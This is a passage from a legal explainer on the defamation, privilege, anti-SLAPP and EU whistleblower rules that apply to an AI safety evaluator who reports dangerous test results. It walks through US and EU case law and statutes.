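In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official who sues over criticism of his official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The Court extended the rule to public figures in 1967.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) concerned Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer whom a magazine had falsely called a communist. The Court held that he was a private person, so he needed to prove only a lower degree of fault than actual malice, usually negligence. But in disputes of public concern, even a private plaintiff must prove actual malice to recover punitive damages or damages for presumed harm.

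Under *Gertz*, a few people are famous enough to be public figures in every dispute. Others are public figures only in controversies they have joined to influence the outcome. The Supreme Court has set no separate rule for companies, so lower courts tend to consider a company's prominence and its role in the controversy. A large AI developer that publishes safety frameworks, promotes its test results and lobbies on AI bills would probably be a public figure in a dispute about its safety tests.

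A start-up that only sells an AI product might not be a public figure. In *Vegod v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that businesses do not become public figures merely by advertising and selling to the public. A speaker also can't make a private company a public figure just by accusing it of something.

The chief executive of a leading developer is almost certainly a public figure, but the manager who approved the test summary probably isn't. If the evaluator names that manager and gets his role wrong, he may need to prove only that she was careless. She can reduce this risk by describing what the company did without naming him or making him identifiable.

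Actual malice is hard to prove. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the speaker seriously doubted the statement. The company's lawyers would look for such doubts in the evaluator's messages. Suppose a colleague had warned her that the target computer was misconfigured, so that almost any attack would have succeeded. If she ignored the warning and posted her accusation an hour later, a jury might find her reckless. If she checked and honestly concluded that the error made no difference, she would have a good defence even if she was mistaken.

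This test is more lenient than the reasonable-belief standard in most whistleblower statutes. An evaluator who sincerely but unreasonably misread her results could lose her retaliation claim and still defeat a public figure's defamation claim.

### The same sentence sent to five audiences

Suppose the evaluator writes, "The company knew its model had carried out a cyberattack in testing when it told the public that the model posed no serious cyber risk." If the executives who approved the summary had never seen her results, she has falsely accused the company of lying, even if the rest of her sentence is true.

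Section 47 of the California Civil Code sets out two kinds of privilege that might protect a whistleblower. Absolute privilege gives complete immunity from defamation liability. Qualified privilege applies only if the speaker acted without malice.

| Audience | Privilege in California | What could still make her liable |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Qualified | Ill will, or reckless disregard of the truth |
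| The state attorney general | Absolute in general, with an exception for some false reports | Knowing or reckless falsehood |
| A congressional hearing | Absolute | Nothing in defamation law, though lying to Congress can be a crime |
| A journalist | None for her own accusation | Actual malice, or negligence if the plaintiff is a private figure |
| Social media | None | The same as for a journalist |

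#### Her manager

Section 47(c) protects a communication made "without malice" between people who share an interest in the subject, such as an employee and a manager responsible for the model. The company would also struggle to prove publication to a third party, because the manager receives the employee's message on its behalf. However, an executive whom the employee accused by name could still sue.

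Unlike actual malice, malice under section 47(c) can consist of hatred or ill will. A message that calls an executive a crook and complains about his personality would therefore help his lawyers prove malice, even if it also contains a sincere safety warning.

#### A regulator

The main California case on reports to officials is the state Supreme Court's *Hagberg v. Calif. Fed. Bank* (2004). A bank employee called the police because she believed a customer, Lydia Hagberg, was trying to cash a counterfeit cheque. While the employee was still on the phone, the bank learned that the cheque was genuine. She tried to cancel the call, but officers handcuffed and searched Hagberg anyway.

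Hagberg sued the bank for slander, false arrest and several other wrongs. The court held that section 47(b) gave the call absolute privilege because the bank had made it to prompt official action. Someone harmed by such a report can sue only for malicious prosecution, which is much harder to prove. The court accepted that the rule would sometimes leave innocent people without compensation, but considered it more important to keep communication with the authorities open.

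Earlier decisions that the court cited with approval suggest that the privilege isn't limited to reports of crime. In one, parents complained to a school principal about a teacher's poor performance. In another, a man told the state's motor vehicle department that his estranged wife was unfit to drive. An evaluator who reports a legal but dangerous model could argue that her case is similar, as long as the agency has the power to act. The court also wrote that whistleblowers' complaints to the State Auditor would necessarily be privileged, which would help anyone who used the attorney general's SB 53 hotline. Someone who reported to a government laboratory that only tests models would have a weaker claim to the privilege.

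California has since narrowed the rule. Under section 47(b)(5), the privilege doesn't cover a false report to a law enforcement agency that someone has committed a crime, or is doing something that requires the agency to intervene, if the person making the report knows it is false or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The attorney general's office enforces the law, so this exception probably applies to reports made there. It would not affect an evaluator who honestly believed her report.

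The privilege can also cover private conversations about whether to go to the authorities. *Hagberg* describes a case in which it protected people discussing whether to ask the attorney general to investigate a recording studio over unpaid royalties to charities. Two evaluators discussing whether to report the company could rely on that decision. In *Slaughter*, the court refused the privilege to a dental insurer that had criticised a dentist in letters to his patients, because the letters were not meant to prepare for or prompt government action.

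#### A regulator in Texas

Texas law gives less protection to someone who volunteers information. In *Hurlbut v. Gulf Atlantic Life Insurance* (1987), an insurer's president told an assistant attorney general that two agents had no authority to sell its policy. The agents, who said the insurer had encouraged them to sell it, were ruined and later sued. The Texas Supreme Court held that the president's statements had only qualified privilege.

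The same court, the Texas Supreme Court, reached a different result in *Shell Oil Company v. Writt* (2015). In 2007 the US Justice Department wrote to Shell about possible bribery in Nigeria by one of its contractors. Shell agreed to investigate itself, spent more than $10 million doing so, and gave the department a confidential report. In it, Shell wrote that an employee, Robert Writt, had been aware of "several red flags". Shell dismissed him, and he sued the company for defamation, alleging that it had falsely accused him of approving bribes.

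The court gave Shell's report absolute privilege because the company was a target of the investigation and seriously expected that prosecutors might charge it. Shell also had little real choice about cooperating. The insurer's president in *Hurlbut* was not a target when he spoke to the authorities, and he stopped when an official suggested that his company might become one.

In Texas, the privilege depends on the kind of proceeding the speaker expects, as well as on whether the listener is an official. If the evaluator sends an unsolicited report, she will probably have only qualified privilege. She might have absolute privilege if prosecutors were already considering a case and asked her to be a witness. A report about a danger that breaks no law is unlikely to have absolute privilege, because she would have no prosecution to expect. But her company could have absolute privilege when it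 answers prosecutors' questions about her, even if its answers are false.

*Qualified Privilege from Defamation*, a commentary in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, criticises the ruling because the court never examined whether Writt was responsible for wrongdoing. The objection is serious because Shell wanted leniency from the prosecutors, which gave it a reason to blame an employee, and absolute privilege would have protected it even if it had done so dishonestly. The court answered that anyone who lies to prosecutors still risks criminal punishment, but prosecuting Shell would not have compensated Writt.

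#### Congress

Section 47(b) also covers statements made in a legislative proceeding, so testimony at a hearing has absolute privilege. A briefing for committee staff who are preparing a hearing probably does too. The privilege is less certain for an email to a member of Congress who isn't conducting an inquiry, and the evaluator would be safer if she asked the member to start one.

#### A journalist

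California has no general privilege for telling the press about a danger. In 1989 its Supreme Court held that the qualified privilege in section 47(c) does not cover a news report merely because it concerns a matter of public interest. The evaluator could also be liable when the newspaper repeats her words, because she gave them to the journalist to be published.

Section 47(d) protects a fair and true account, given to the press, of what someone said in court or in another public official proceeding. An engineer who has filed a lawsuit can tell a journalist what the complaint alleges. An evaluator probably can't use this privilege to tell a journalist about a confidential report made to the attorney general, because that process isn't public. The privilege also doesn't cover disclosures that breach a court order or a legal duty of confidentiality.

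#### Social media

A post on X can do more damage than an email because it reaches more people, and posting there does not itself make a statement privileged. Courts consider the setting when deciding whether a statement asserts a fact, and readers expect exaggeration on social media. That would help someone who called a company reckless, but it would not help the evaluator much, because readers would take a claim about test results as fact when it came from the person who ran the tests.

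Colleagues who only repost a whistleblower's words online are probably immune from defamation claims. In 2006 the California Supreme Court held that a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects internet users who pass on someone else's content. A colleague who adds "I was there, and this is true" can be liable for that new statement.

### Laws that grant immunity

Laws against retaliation generally provide no express immunity from defamation claims. The evaluator could argue that the claim was itself retaliation, as she could in a lawsuit over her NDA, but only while defending against it. Her argument would be even weaker if an executive personally sued over damage to his reputation, because these laws mainly restrict the employer.

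In 2001, Congress gave airlines and their employees immunity from civil liability for reporting suspicious behaviour to the security authorities. The immunity does not apply if they know the report is false or recklessly disregard whether it is true.

The Supreme Court applied that immunity in *Air Wisconsin v. Hoeper* (2014), reproduced by FindLaw. William Hoeper, a pilot in a programme that let some pilots carry guns, lost his temper during his last chance to pass a simulator flight test. Air Wisconsin told the Transportation Security Administration that he might be armed, that it was concerned about his mental stability and that it had dismissed him that day. Officers took him off a plane and searched him.

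A jury awarded Hoeper about $1.2 million for defamation. The Colorado Supreme Court upheld the award, partly because the airline had overstated the facts, for example by saying it had already dismissed Hoeper when it did not do so until the next day.

The US Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a reporter keeps the immunity unless the report is materially false, meaning that the truth would have made a difference to a reasonable security officer. Everyone involved knew that Hoeper was about to lose his job, so the wrong date didn't matter. Three justices agreed with the rule but would not have applied all of it in the airline's favour.

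If Congress passed a similar law for AI, an evaluator who told an agency that a model had broken into three networks when it had broken into two would almost certainly keep her immunity. That would suit early warnings, which people often have to write before they know every detail. But such immunity can also leave the person accused without compensation. In the airline case, it protected an employer that had reported a worker, Hoeper, who got nothing for the damage to his reputation. An AI company accused by one of its evaluators would be much better placed than Hoeper was to defend itself in public.

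Section 47.1 of the California Civil Code makes statements about sexual assault, harassment or discrimination privileged if they are made without malice and the speaker has, or once had, a reasonable basis for filing a complaint. The section doesn't limit the audience, so it can protect a social media post as well as a complaint to an employer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 933 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2023) analyses the bill that became section 47.1.

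A defendant who wins under section 47.1 can recover legal fees and triple damages for any harm the lawsuit caused. This raises the financial risk for an employer that sues mainly to frighten someone. Cowan and Fordiani (2026), in *New California law protects sexual assault/ harrassment survivors from retaliatory lawsuits*, describe the section as a way for survivors to fight back.

The section would not protect the evaluator's report about cyberattacks. It probably also would not protect Devin Kim's warning that Grok treated racial groups differently, because he described a chatbot's behaviour rather than discrimination against himself.

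Legislators could write a similar privilege for safety reports. The strongest objection is that evaluators, unlike harassment victims describing what happened to them, interpret technical results that the public usually can't check. An honest mistake could seriously harm a company. Requiring evaluators to report to an authority before going public would reduce that risk but would delay an urgent warning. The European Union's whistleblowing directive already has an immunity clause that expressly covers defamation.

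An evaluator sued for defamation over a safety report may have to pay for a long defence even if she is right, unless her state lets courts dismiss weak claims early.

### When the employer defames the worker

A company can also damage the reputation of a worker who has raised concerns. OpenAI's public statement about the three researchers it fired in the autumn of 2026 could harm their careers. If they sued, they would have to prove that OpenAI's claim that they mishandled sensitive information was false. A court might also treat them as public figures in this dispute because they have discussed it in public. In that case, they would also have to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which would be difficult if the company had relied on an internal investigation.

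Private references can do as much damage, since a handful of companies employ many of the people who test advanced models. In California, a former employer has qualified privilege when it answers a prospective employer's questions about a worker's performance based on credible evidence and without malice. Section 47(c) withholds this privilege from comments about legally protected speech or activities. The privilege probably would not protect a company that answered a reference request by falsely claiming that the evaluator had made up her report to the attorney general.

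Cristina Balan's case against Tesla shows how long such a dispute can last. Arise News' *Tesla Whistleblower Wins Key Legal Victory in Battle Against Elon Musk* reports that Balan, an engineer, lost her job in 2014 after warning that carpets curling under the pedals could be dangerous. The Huffington Post published an article about her in 2017, and she alleges that Tesla responded by falsely accusing her of stealing company money and resources.

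Balan sued Tesla for defamation in Washington State in January 2019. Tesla pointed to an arbitration clause in her employment agreement. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the clause covered her whole claim, although Tesla had made the statements at issue years after she left. She then added a claim against Elon Musk over a statement he allegedly made in August 2019.

The arbitrator ruled for Tesla and Musk on 3 November 2021 without deciding whether the statements were true. He applied California law, which allows one year to sue for defamation, and Balan had filed her claim against Tesla sixteen months after the company's statement. Her claim would have been on time under Washington law, which allows two years. A federal judge in California confirmed the award in 2022.

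On 14 April 2025, the Ninth Circuit cancelled that confirmation in *Tesla Motors, Inc. v. Balan* (2025). A federal court can normally hear a dispute under state law only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Tesla had asked the judge to confirm an award of zero dollars. The Ninth Circuit ruled that he could not use the value of Balan's original claim to meet the $75,000 requirement, so he had no power to confirm the award.

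The Ninth Circuit cancelled only the judge's order and did not set aside the arbitration award, so Arise News went too far in writing that the ruling "effectively nullifies the arbitration result". Under California law, an unconfirmed award still binds the parties as a written contract would. Courthouse News' *Ex-Tesla engineer fights arbitration award at Ninth Circuit* reports that Balan had argued that a state court should decide whether the award was valid.

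Balan said after the ruling that she hoped to start a new lawsuit and face Musk before a jury. She would first have to overcome the award and the time limit. No later ruling appears to be public, and no court has yet decided whether Tesla's statements about her were true.

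## What can a whistleblower do against a retaliatory lawsuit?

In California, a person sued by a company over a public statement can ask the court to strike the claim before the expensive part of the case begins. If she succeeds, the company must pay her legal fees. This works well against a weak defamation claim, but less well against a claim that she broke an NDA. It is also becoming less effective in federal court.

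Lawyers call a suit meant to silence a critic a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation). A company that files one may not expect to win, but it gets much of what it wants if the critic spends her savings on lawyers and her former colleagues keep quiet.

### How California's motion to strike works

The California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure section 425.16* gives a defendant 60 days after she receives the complaint to file a "special motion to strike". She must first show that the claim arises from one of four kinds of protected activity:

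- a statement made before a legislative, executive, judicial or other official proceeding;
- a statement connected with an issue that such a body is considering;
- a statement made in a public forum about an issue of public interest;
- other conduct that exercises the right of free speech or petition on a public issue.

A post on X about a model that can carry out cyberattacks fits the third category. When courts decide whether an issue is of public interest, they consider whether it could affect many people beyond those directly involved, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *California*. A report to the attorney general should fit one of the first two categories.

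Private reports are less certain to be protected. In *FilmOn.com v. DoubleVerify* (2019), DoubleVerify had told paying advertisers, in confidential reports, that a video company's websites contained adult content and infringed copyright. The California Supreme Court held that section 425.16 did not protect those reports, because they contributed nothing to public debate. An outside testing firm that sends a confidential report to a single client could fail at this stage for the same reason.

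If the defendant passes the first stage, the company must show a "probability" of winning. Courts interpret that word loosely, so a claim with minimal merit survives. The judge reads sworn statements from both sides but doesn't decide whom to believe.

Suppose the evaluator wrote publicly that the company knew about the successful attack when it called the model safe. Executives could swear that they had never seen her results, and that might be enough evidence that her statement was false. But if the company is a public figure, it also needs evidence of actual malice, such as a message showing that she doubted it.

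The company may not have that message yet. Filing the motion stops both sides from demanding documents and testimony until the judge rules, unless the judge allows a specific request for good cause. The evaluator can't demand the test records either, but that matters less to her because the company has to produce the evidence at this stage.

The court should hear the motion within 30 days if its schedule allows. If the evaluator wins, the company must pay her legal fees. If she loses, the company can't use the ruling against her at trial, and she owes its fees only if her motion was frivolous or meant to cause delay.

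A company can't avoid paying a defendant's legal fees simply by dropping the case. Scott Cargle, a former employee of a subsidiary of the recording-technology company Ampex, criticised Ampex's management anonymously on a Yahoo message board. Ampex sued him, then withdrew the suit before the court ruled on his motion to strike it. In *Ampex v. Cargle* (2005), an appeals court held that he was still entitled to his fees. The court treated the message board as a public forum and the management of a listed company as an issue of public interest.

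A defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion in California state court can appeal at once. The California Supreme Court held in *Varian Medical Systems v. Delfino* (2005) that the trial has to wait for that appeal. Varian, a medical equipment maker, had sued two former employees over a long campaign of hostile internet posts, and a jury awarded it $775,000. The court threw out the judgment because the trial had gone ahead during the employees' appeal.

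### Claims for breach of contract

An anti-SLAPP motion can also defeat a contract claim if the alleged breach was protected speech. Timo Uusi-Kerttula, a former employee of the clothing company Nygård, described unpleasant working conditions there in an interview with a Finnish magazine. The company sued him and the publisher for defamation and breach of his confidentiality obligations, among other things. In *Nygård v. Uusi-Kerttula* (2008), a California appeals court held that the state's anti-SLAPP statute, section 425.16, covered the interview and upheld the dismissal of the whole case.

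The ruling helps people who talk to the press about matters of public interest, but it does not allow them to break an NDA. Nygård lost its contract claim because it had not shown that its former employee revealed anything confidential. An AI company could probably show that the evaluator's test results were confidential, so her motion would pass the first stage but might well fail at the second.

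An employer can also avoid the motion by using arbitration. In *Sheppard v. Lightpost Museum Fund* (2006), a California appeals court held that section 425.16 does not apply to claims in arbitration. Someone who, like Sarah Wynn-Williams, faces an arbitration claim under a non-disparagement clause therefore can't use the motion to end the claim or recover their costs.

### The doubt over federal court

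A company can sue in federal court if the worker is from another state and enough money is at stake, or if it adds a claim under federal law, such as theft of trade secrets. The anti-SLAPP motion applies only to state-law claims, so the federal claim would continue even if the judge struck the defamation claim.

California's procedure is also weaker there. The table is based on the Ninth Circuit's *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *California Anti-SLAPP Law Takes a Hit in Supreme Court Ruling* (2026), an article by three practising lawyers.

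| | California state court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the motion | 60 days, unless the judge allows longer | As late as 30 days after the parties finish gathering evidence |
| Gathering of evidence | Stops when the defendant files | Does not stop automatically |
| Can the company amend its complaint to save it? | No | Usually |
| Appeal if the motion fails | Immediately | Normally only after the final judgment |
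| Fees for a successful defendant | Yes | Yes, for now |

In *Gopher Media*, a San Diego marketing company and its owner sued a pizza shop after a quarrel over parking spaces. The shop counterclaimed for defamation over many negative online reviews, and the marketing company tried to strike the counterclaim and lost. In October 2025 eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit unanimously refused to hear its appeal, overruling a 2003 decision that had allowed such appeals. They reasoned that the motion overlaps with the merits of the case, and that a defendant can challenge the ruling and recover her fees after trial.

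The case also illustrates why an immediate appeal can be unfair. In *Brief in Opposition*, written for the pizza shop, Praskievicz (2026) says that the marketing company paid its staff to post the reviews and filed its motion more than two years after the counterclaims, with a trial approaching. This is one side's account, but an appeal at that point can delay a legitimate defamation claim as easily as it can protect a whistleblower.

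The judges assumed, without deciding, that California's statute applies in federal court. Two wrote separately that it does, because it creates a real right to recover fees. Four thought it was merely a state procedure, which federal courts should not use. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* quotes their view that the fee award is "all that really remains" of the statute in federal court.

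In January 2026, the US Supreme Court strengthened the case against using California's anti-SLAPP law in federal court. *Berk v. Choy* concerned a Delaware rule that patients suing for medical malpractice must file an expert's sworn statement with their complaint. The Court unanimously held that federal courts can't apply the rule, because the federal rules already specify what a complaint needs. Lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law point out that California's law similarly requires the company suing to produce evidence earlier than the federal rules do.

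*Berk* did not mention anti-SLAPP laws. *Brief in Opposition* (Schnitzer, Randazza and colleagues, 2026) quotes a federal judge in California who wrote in March that *Berk* had not directly overruled the Ninth Circuit's precedents. The Supreme Court declined to review *Gopher Media* on 15 June (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) and turned away a similar challenge to Nevada's law on 5 October (*Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). A whistleblower sued in federal court in California can therefore still file an anti-SLAPP motion, but she should not plan her defence around it. Federal appeals courts that cover New York, Texas, Georgia and Washington, D.C. have refused to apply several anti-SLAPP laws.

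### Protection in other states

The term SLAPP originally covered only suits against people who had spoken to a government body about government action, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Anti-SLAPP Statutes* (2025). Some state laws are still almost that narrow. Massachusetts mainly protects people who petition the government, so an evaluator there could use its law if the company sued over her report to a regulator, but probably not if it sued over an interview about working conditions.

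Deseret News (2025) reports that in the Institute's 2025 grading, 25 states received an A and 12 received an F for having no anti-SLAPP law. Michigan and South Dakota have since passed one. South Dakota was the fortieth state to do so, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Missouri Strengthens Anti-SLAPP Protections, Adopts UPEPA Model*. In Wyoming, an anti-SLAPP bill failed in March 2026 for the second year in a row (Haynes Boone's *Prather in WyoFile* (2026)). Congress has not passed a federal anti-SLAPP law.

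Most of the recent laws follow the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a model law that at least seventeen state legislatures have adopted. As in California, the whistleblower normally has 60 days to file a motion to dismiss, the case pauses, and a company that can't support every part of its claim must pay her legal fees. Without such a law, she can still ask a judge to dismiss a legally hopeless claim. But a company that alleges facts that would support its claim if true can usually proceed to gathering evidence, and she normally pays her own lawyers even if she wins.

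A strong anti-SLAPP law can still leave workers unprotected. In 2019 Texas, where xAI's owner SpaceX is based, exempted employers' claims over trade secrets and non-disparagement agreements from its law. Those are the claims an AI company would be most likely to bring against a former employee. New York's law is more helpful against defamation claims. Since 2020 it has required even a private person or company to prove actual malice when suing over a statement on a matter of public interest.

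### When the lawsuit is itself retaliation

A lawsuit can harm a worker more than a dismissal, and some whistleblower laws are broad enough to cover retaliatory suits. New York's section 740 defines retaliation to include acts that would damage a former employee's current or future employment. A trade-secret suit could easily do that, since few AI companies would hire someone whose last employer accuses her of theft. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies less clearly to lawsuits, because it concerns the terms and conditions of employment.

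Courts are reluctant to punish anyone for suing, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, including its courts. An employer that sues out of anger can still pursue a valid claim.

The leading case is *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could stop an employer's lawsuit only if it was both retaliatory and baseless. An Arizona waitress had complained to the Board that the restaurant dismissed her for organising a union. She and others picketed the restaurant, which sued them for libel and other wrongs. The Court added in 2002 that a suit isn't baseless merely because the employer loses.

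Lower courts have used a similar test under other employment laws. In *Darveau v. Detecon* (2008), a former employee sued for unpaid overtime, and the company soon sued him for fraud. A federal appeals court let his retaliation claim go ahead because he alleged that the company's suit had no reasonable basis.

The evaluator's defense would depend on whom she had told. If she sent a confidential report to California's attorney general and the company sued under her NDA, the company couldn't enforce the NDA against that report under SB 53, and she would have a strong argument that the suit was baseless. If she gave the same report to a newspaper, the company would have a reasonable contract claim, and evidence that executives wanted revenge probably wouldn't change that.

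In California, the absolute privilege that protects a whistleblower's report to officials also protects what the company writes in its lawsuit. She would generally have to defeat the suit first, and then sue for malicious prosecution by showing that the company acted with malice and without probable cause. If she defeated the suit through an anti-SLAPP motion, her claim would be called a "SLAPPback". The company could move to strike that claim, but could not recover its fees even if the motion succeeded.

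### Employers can use the same motion

Section 425.16 protects any defendant, so an employer can file a motion to strike against a worker who sues it. Stanley Wilson, a CNN producer, alleged that the network had discriminated against him and fired him in retaliation for complaining. CNN said it had fired him for plagiarism. In *Wilson v. CNN* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to exempt discrimination and retaliation claims from the statute, and held that an employer can reach the second stage even if the worker alleges a bad motive.

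But the court also held that most employment decisions are not protected speech. CNN's decision to dismiss Wilson, a writer, for plagiarism was an exception, because a news organisation needs to control the integrity of what it publishes. The court sent that part of his case back for a judge to decide whether it had minimal merit. His other discrimination and retaliation claims could continue without that test.

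An AI company would find it hard to argue that dismissing an evaluator was an exercise of free speech. It might have a better argument if her job included writing its public safety reports. She would then have to produce evidence of retaliation before she could demand the company's files, which would contain most of that evidence. Even a failed motion could delay her case during an appeal.

An employer can use an anti-SLAPP motion to defeat a whistleblower's own claim, as the city did in *Brown v. City of Inglewood* (2023). Wanda Brown, the city's elected treasurer, said that the mayor and council had cut her pay and duties after she reported suspected financial misconduct. An appeals court struck her whistleblower claim because section 1102.5 protects employees and an elected official is not one. The California Supreme Court agreed in 2025. A freelance red-teamer who sued under section 1102.5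 could lose at the same early stage for not being an employee, and might then have to pay the company's legal fees.

### Tesla's lawsuit and Theranos's threats

In 2018, Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, gave Business Insider internal information about wasted materials and batteries he believed were damaged. Tesla sued him in federal court that June for taking trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement, among other claims. He went to the SEC only after Tesla sued. Tesla later put its losses at $167 million.

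Tesla did not sue Tripp for defamation, so he gained little from the rules that make defamation hard to prove. He sued Tesla for defamation and lost. In late 2020 he settled by agreeing to pay Tesla $400,000 and admitting that he had broken trade-secret and computer-crime laws. His case is little guide to the risks for someone who reports only to the authorities, but it shows how expensive it can be to send internal data to a journalist first.

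Tyler Shultz was never sued, but resisting the threat of a lawsuit cost his family a great deal of money. He worked at Theranos, the blood-testing company, and in 2014 complained about its quality checks to its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and to New York state regulators. After he became a source for the Wall Street Journal, the company's lawyers accused him of leaking trade secrets and threatened to sue unless he signed a statement about his contacts with the reporter.

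Tyler Shultz refused to sign, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his lawyers. A jury convicted Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes of fraud in 2022. The family could not have recovered the legal fees under any anti-SLAPP law, because Theranos had not sued him, so there was no claim for a court to strike.

### Have AI developers sued people who report safety concerns?

No AI developer appears to have publicly sued anyone for defamation for reporting a safety concern. This is weak evidence that companies don't threaten such lawsuits, because demand letters and arbitrations usually stay private, as Shultz's experience did until he chose to describe it.

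Developers do sue former staff for other reasons. In August 2025, xAI accused a former researcher, Xuechen Li, of taking secrets about Grok to OpenAI (*X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). That dispute was about competition, and nothing in the published account suggests that Li had raised a safety concern. Devin Kim did raise safety concerns at xAI, but he is the plaintiff. Meta's claim against Wynn-Williams rests on a contract and concerns a memoir about executives' conduct, not a warning about an AI model.

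OpenAI has used legal demands against outside critics without suing them. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Some recipients called the subpoenas intimidation.

A developer has good reasons not to sue an employee for defamation over a safety report, because the suit would draw attention to the danger and could expose the test records. A private claim under the employee's contract would avoid much of this. Fear of a lawsuit is reasonable, but an employee who has signed an NDA has more reason to worry about a contract claim than about defamation.

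### Who pays for the defence

A right to recover fees makes it easier to find a lawyer. California courts can increase an anti-SLAPP fee award to reflect the risk a lawyer took by working without payment, so some lawyers will take a strong case on those terms.

The money may arrive late, though. Spencer Cornelia, a YouTuber, published interviews about a wealth coach between December 2020 and February 2021, and the coach sued him for defamation in Nevada. Cornelia won, and in February 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed a ruling that had denied him protection under Nevada's anti-SLAPP law. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, who represent him and another defendant, as of August 2026 the trial court had still not decided what he should receive. Filings in the case mention $600,000.

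Ordinary home insurance often doesn't cover defamation, but an "umbrella" policy, which adds liability cover, may pay for a lawyer. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate falsehoods and claims connected with the policyholder's work, and they rarely cover breach of an NDA or theft of trade secrets. Organisations can also have trouble getting cover. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed, said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

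California employers must normally cover costs that employees incur in doing their jobs. In *Nicholas Laboratories v. Chen* (2011), an appeals court held that this rule doesn't apply when the employer itself sues the employee. But if a developer sued a testing firm's employee over a report she wrote as part of her work, the rule might require her firm to pay for her defence.

Nonprofits and crowdfunding can pay some of the remaining legal costs, but charities have to choose their cases and usually prefer accurate, well-documented reports. Anyone who receives a threatening letter should tell their insurer immediately, even if the claim seems absurd, because they can lose coverage if they give notice late.

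## How does European Union law protect the same report?

EU law probably protects an evaluator employed in the European Union from dismissal and defamation claims, whether she reports the dangerous model or the company's false account of its tests. Like most American whistleblower laws, it protects only reports of law-breaking. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing the model with weak safeguards may be a breach.

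Her protection comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), often called the Whistleblowing Directive. A directive requires member states to pass laws that achieve a set result, so she would bring her claim under the law of the country where she worked, such as Ireland or Germany. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to pass these laws.

### Who may report

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. They include employees, freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, the staff of contractors and suppliers, former staff and job applicants. The ban on retaliation also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and anyone who confidentially helps the whistleblower in a work-related context.

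Outside evaluators are much better off under these rules than in the United States. The Directive protects a testing firm's employee who reports a developer she deals with through her job. It also protects her firm and lists early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as a form of retaliation, so a developer that dropped the firm because of her report could be liable. An academic who tests a model through an ordinary account is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the developer's power to close the account makes this a work-related context.

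The listed forms of retaliation also include threats, harm to reputation on social media, and industry-wide blacklisting, which is a worry in a field with so few employers.

### What the AI Act adds

Under the Directive, a breach is conduct that violates certain EU laws or defeats their purpose. A worker may report a reasonable suspicion of a breach, an attempt to conceal one, or a breach that is very likely to happen. To be protected, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope, so she keeps her protection if she makes a reasonable mistake about either.

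The AI Act isn't in the annex that lists the laws the Directive covers, but Article 87 of the Act provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

The most useful part of the AI Act for the evaluator is Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Koivula, who works for the Future of Life Institute, and Koch, who works for AIWI, give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

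The evaluator has seen her model carry out an attack that could cripple critical infrastructure, and she believes anyone could get around its safeguards. That gives her reasonable grounds to think the company has failed to reduce a systemic risk. She doesn't have to foresee 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it doesn't matter whether a human directs the attack. The company could argue that tens of millions of dollars in damage is too little to be systemic, but the threat to infrastructure weakens that argument.

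The Directive separately covers her report about the false account of the tests, because its annex includes the EU law on unfair commercial practices, which forbids misleading consumers. If the company sells the model only to businesses, she would have to rely on the AI Act instead, for example by showing that the company gave the same false account to regulators.

### When the protection began

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union amended the AI Act the month before, but did not change Article 87 or its starting date. The amendments postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Staff who work on those systems will have fewer breaches to report until then. The amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

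The amendments also gave whistleblowers a new violation to report, because since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to sell an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards against producing them.

Workers who reported a breach of the AI Act before 2 August 2026 are in a weaker position. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, warned that protection against retaliation would cover such reports only from that date. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued instead that the Directive already covered the AI Act because it covers product safety laws and the Act is one. This argument is doubtful, because the Directive relies on a list of named laws, and legislators would have had little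 reason to write Article 87 if the AI Act had already been covered.

An early reporter has a better argument for protection if the same facts also suggested a breach of a law listed in the annex, such as one on consumer protection, data protection or network security. Someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act and still has her job could report it again now.

### Reporting channels and deadlines

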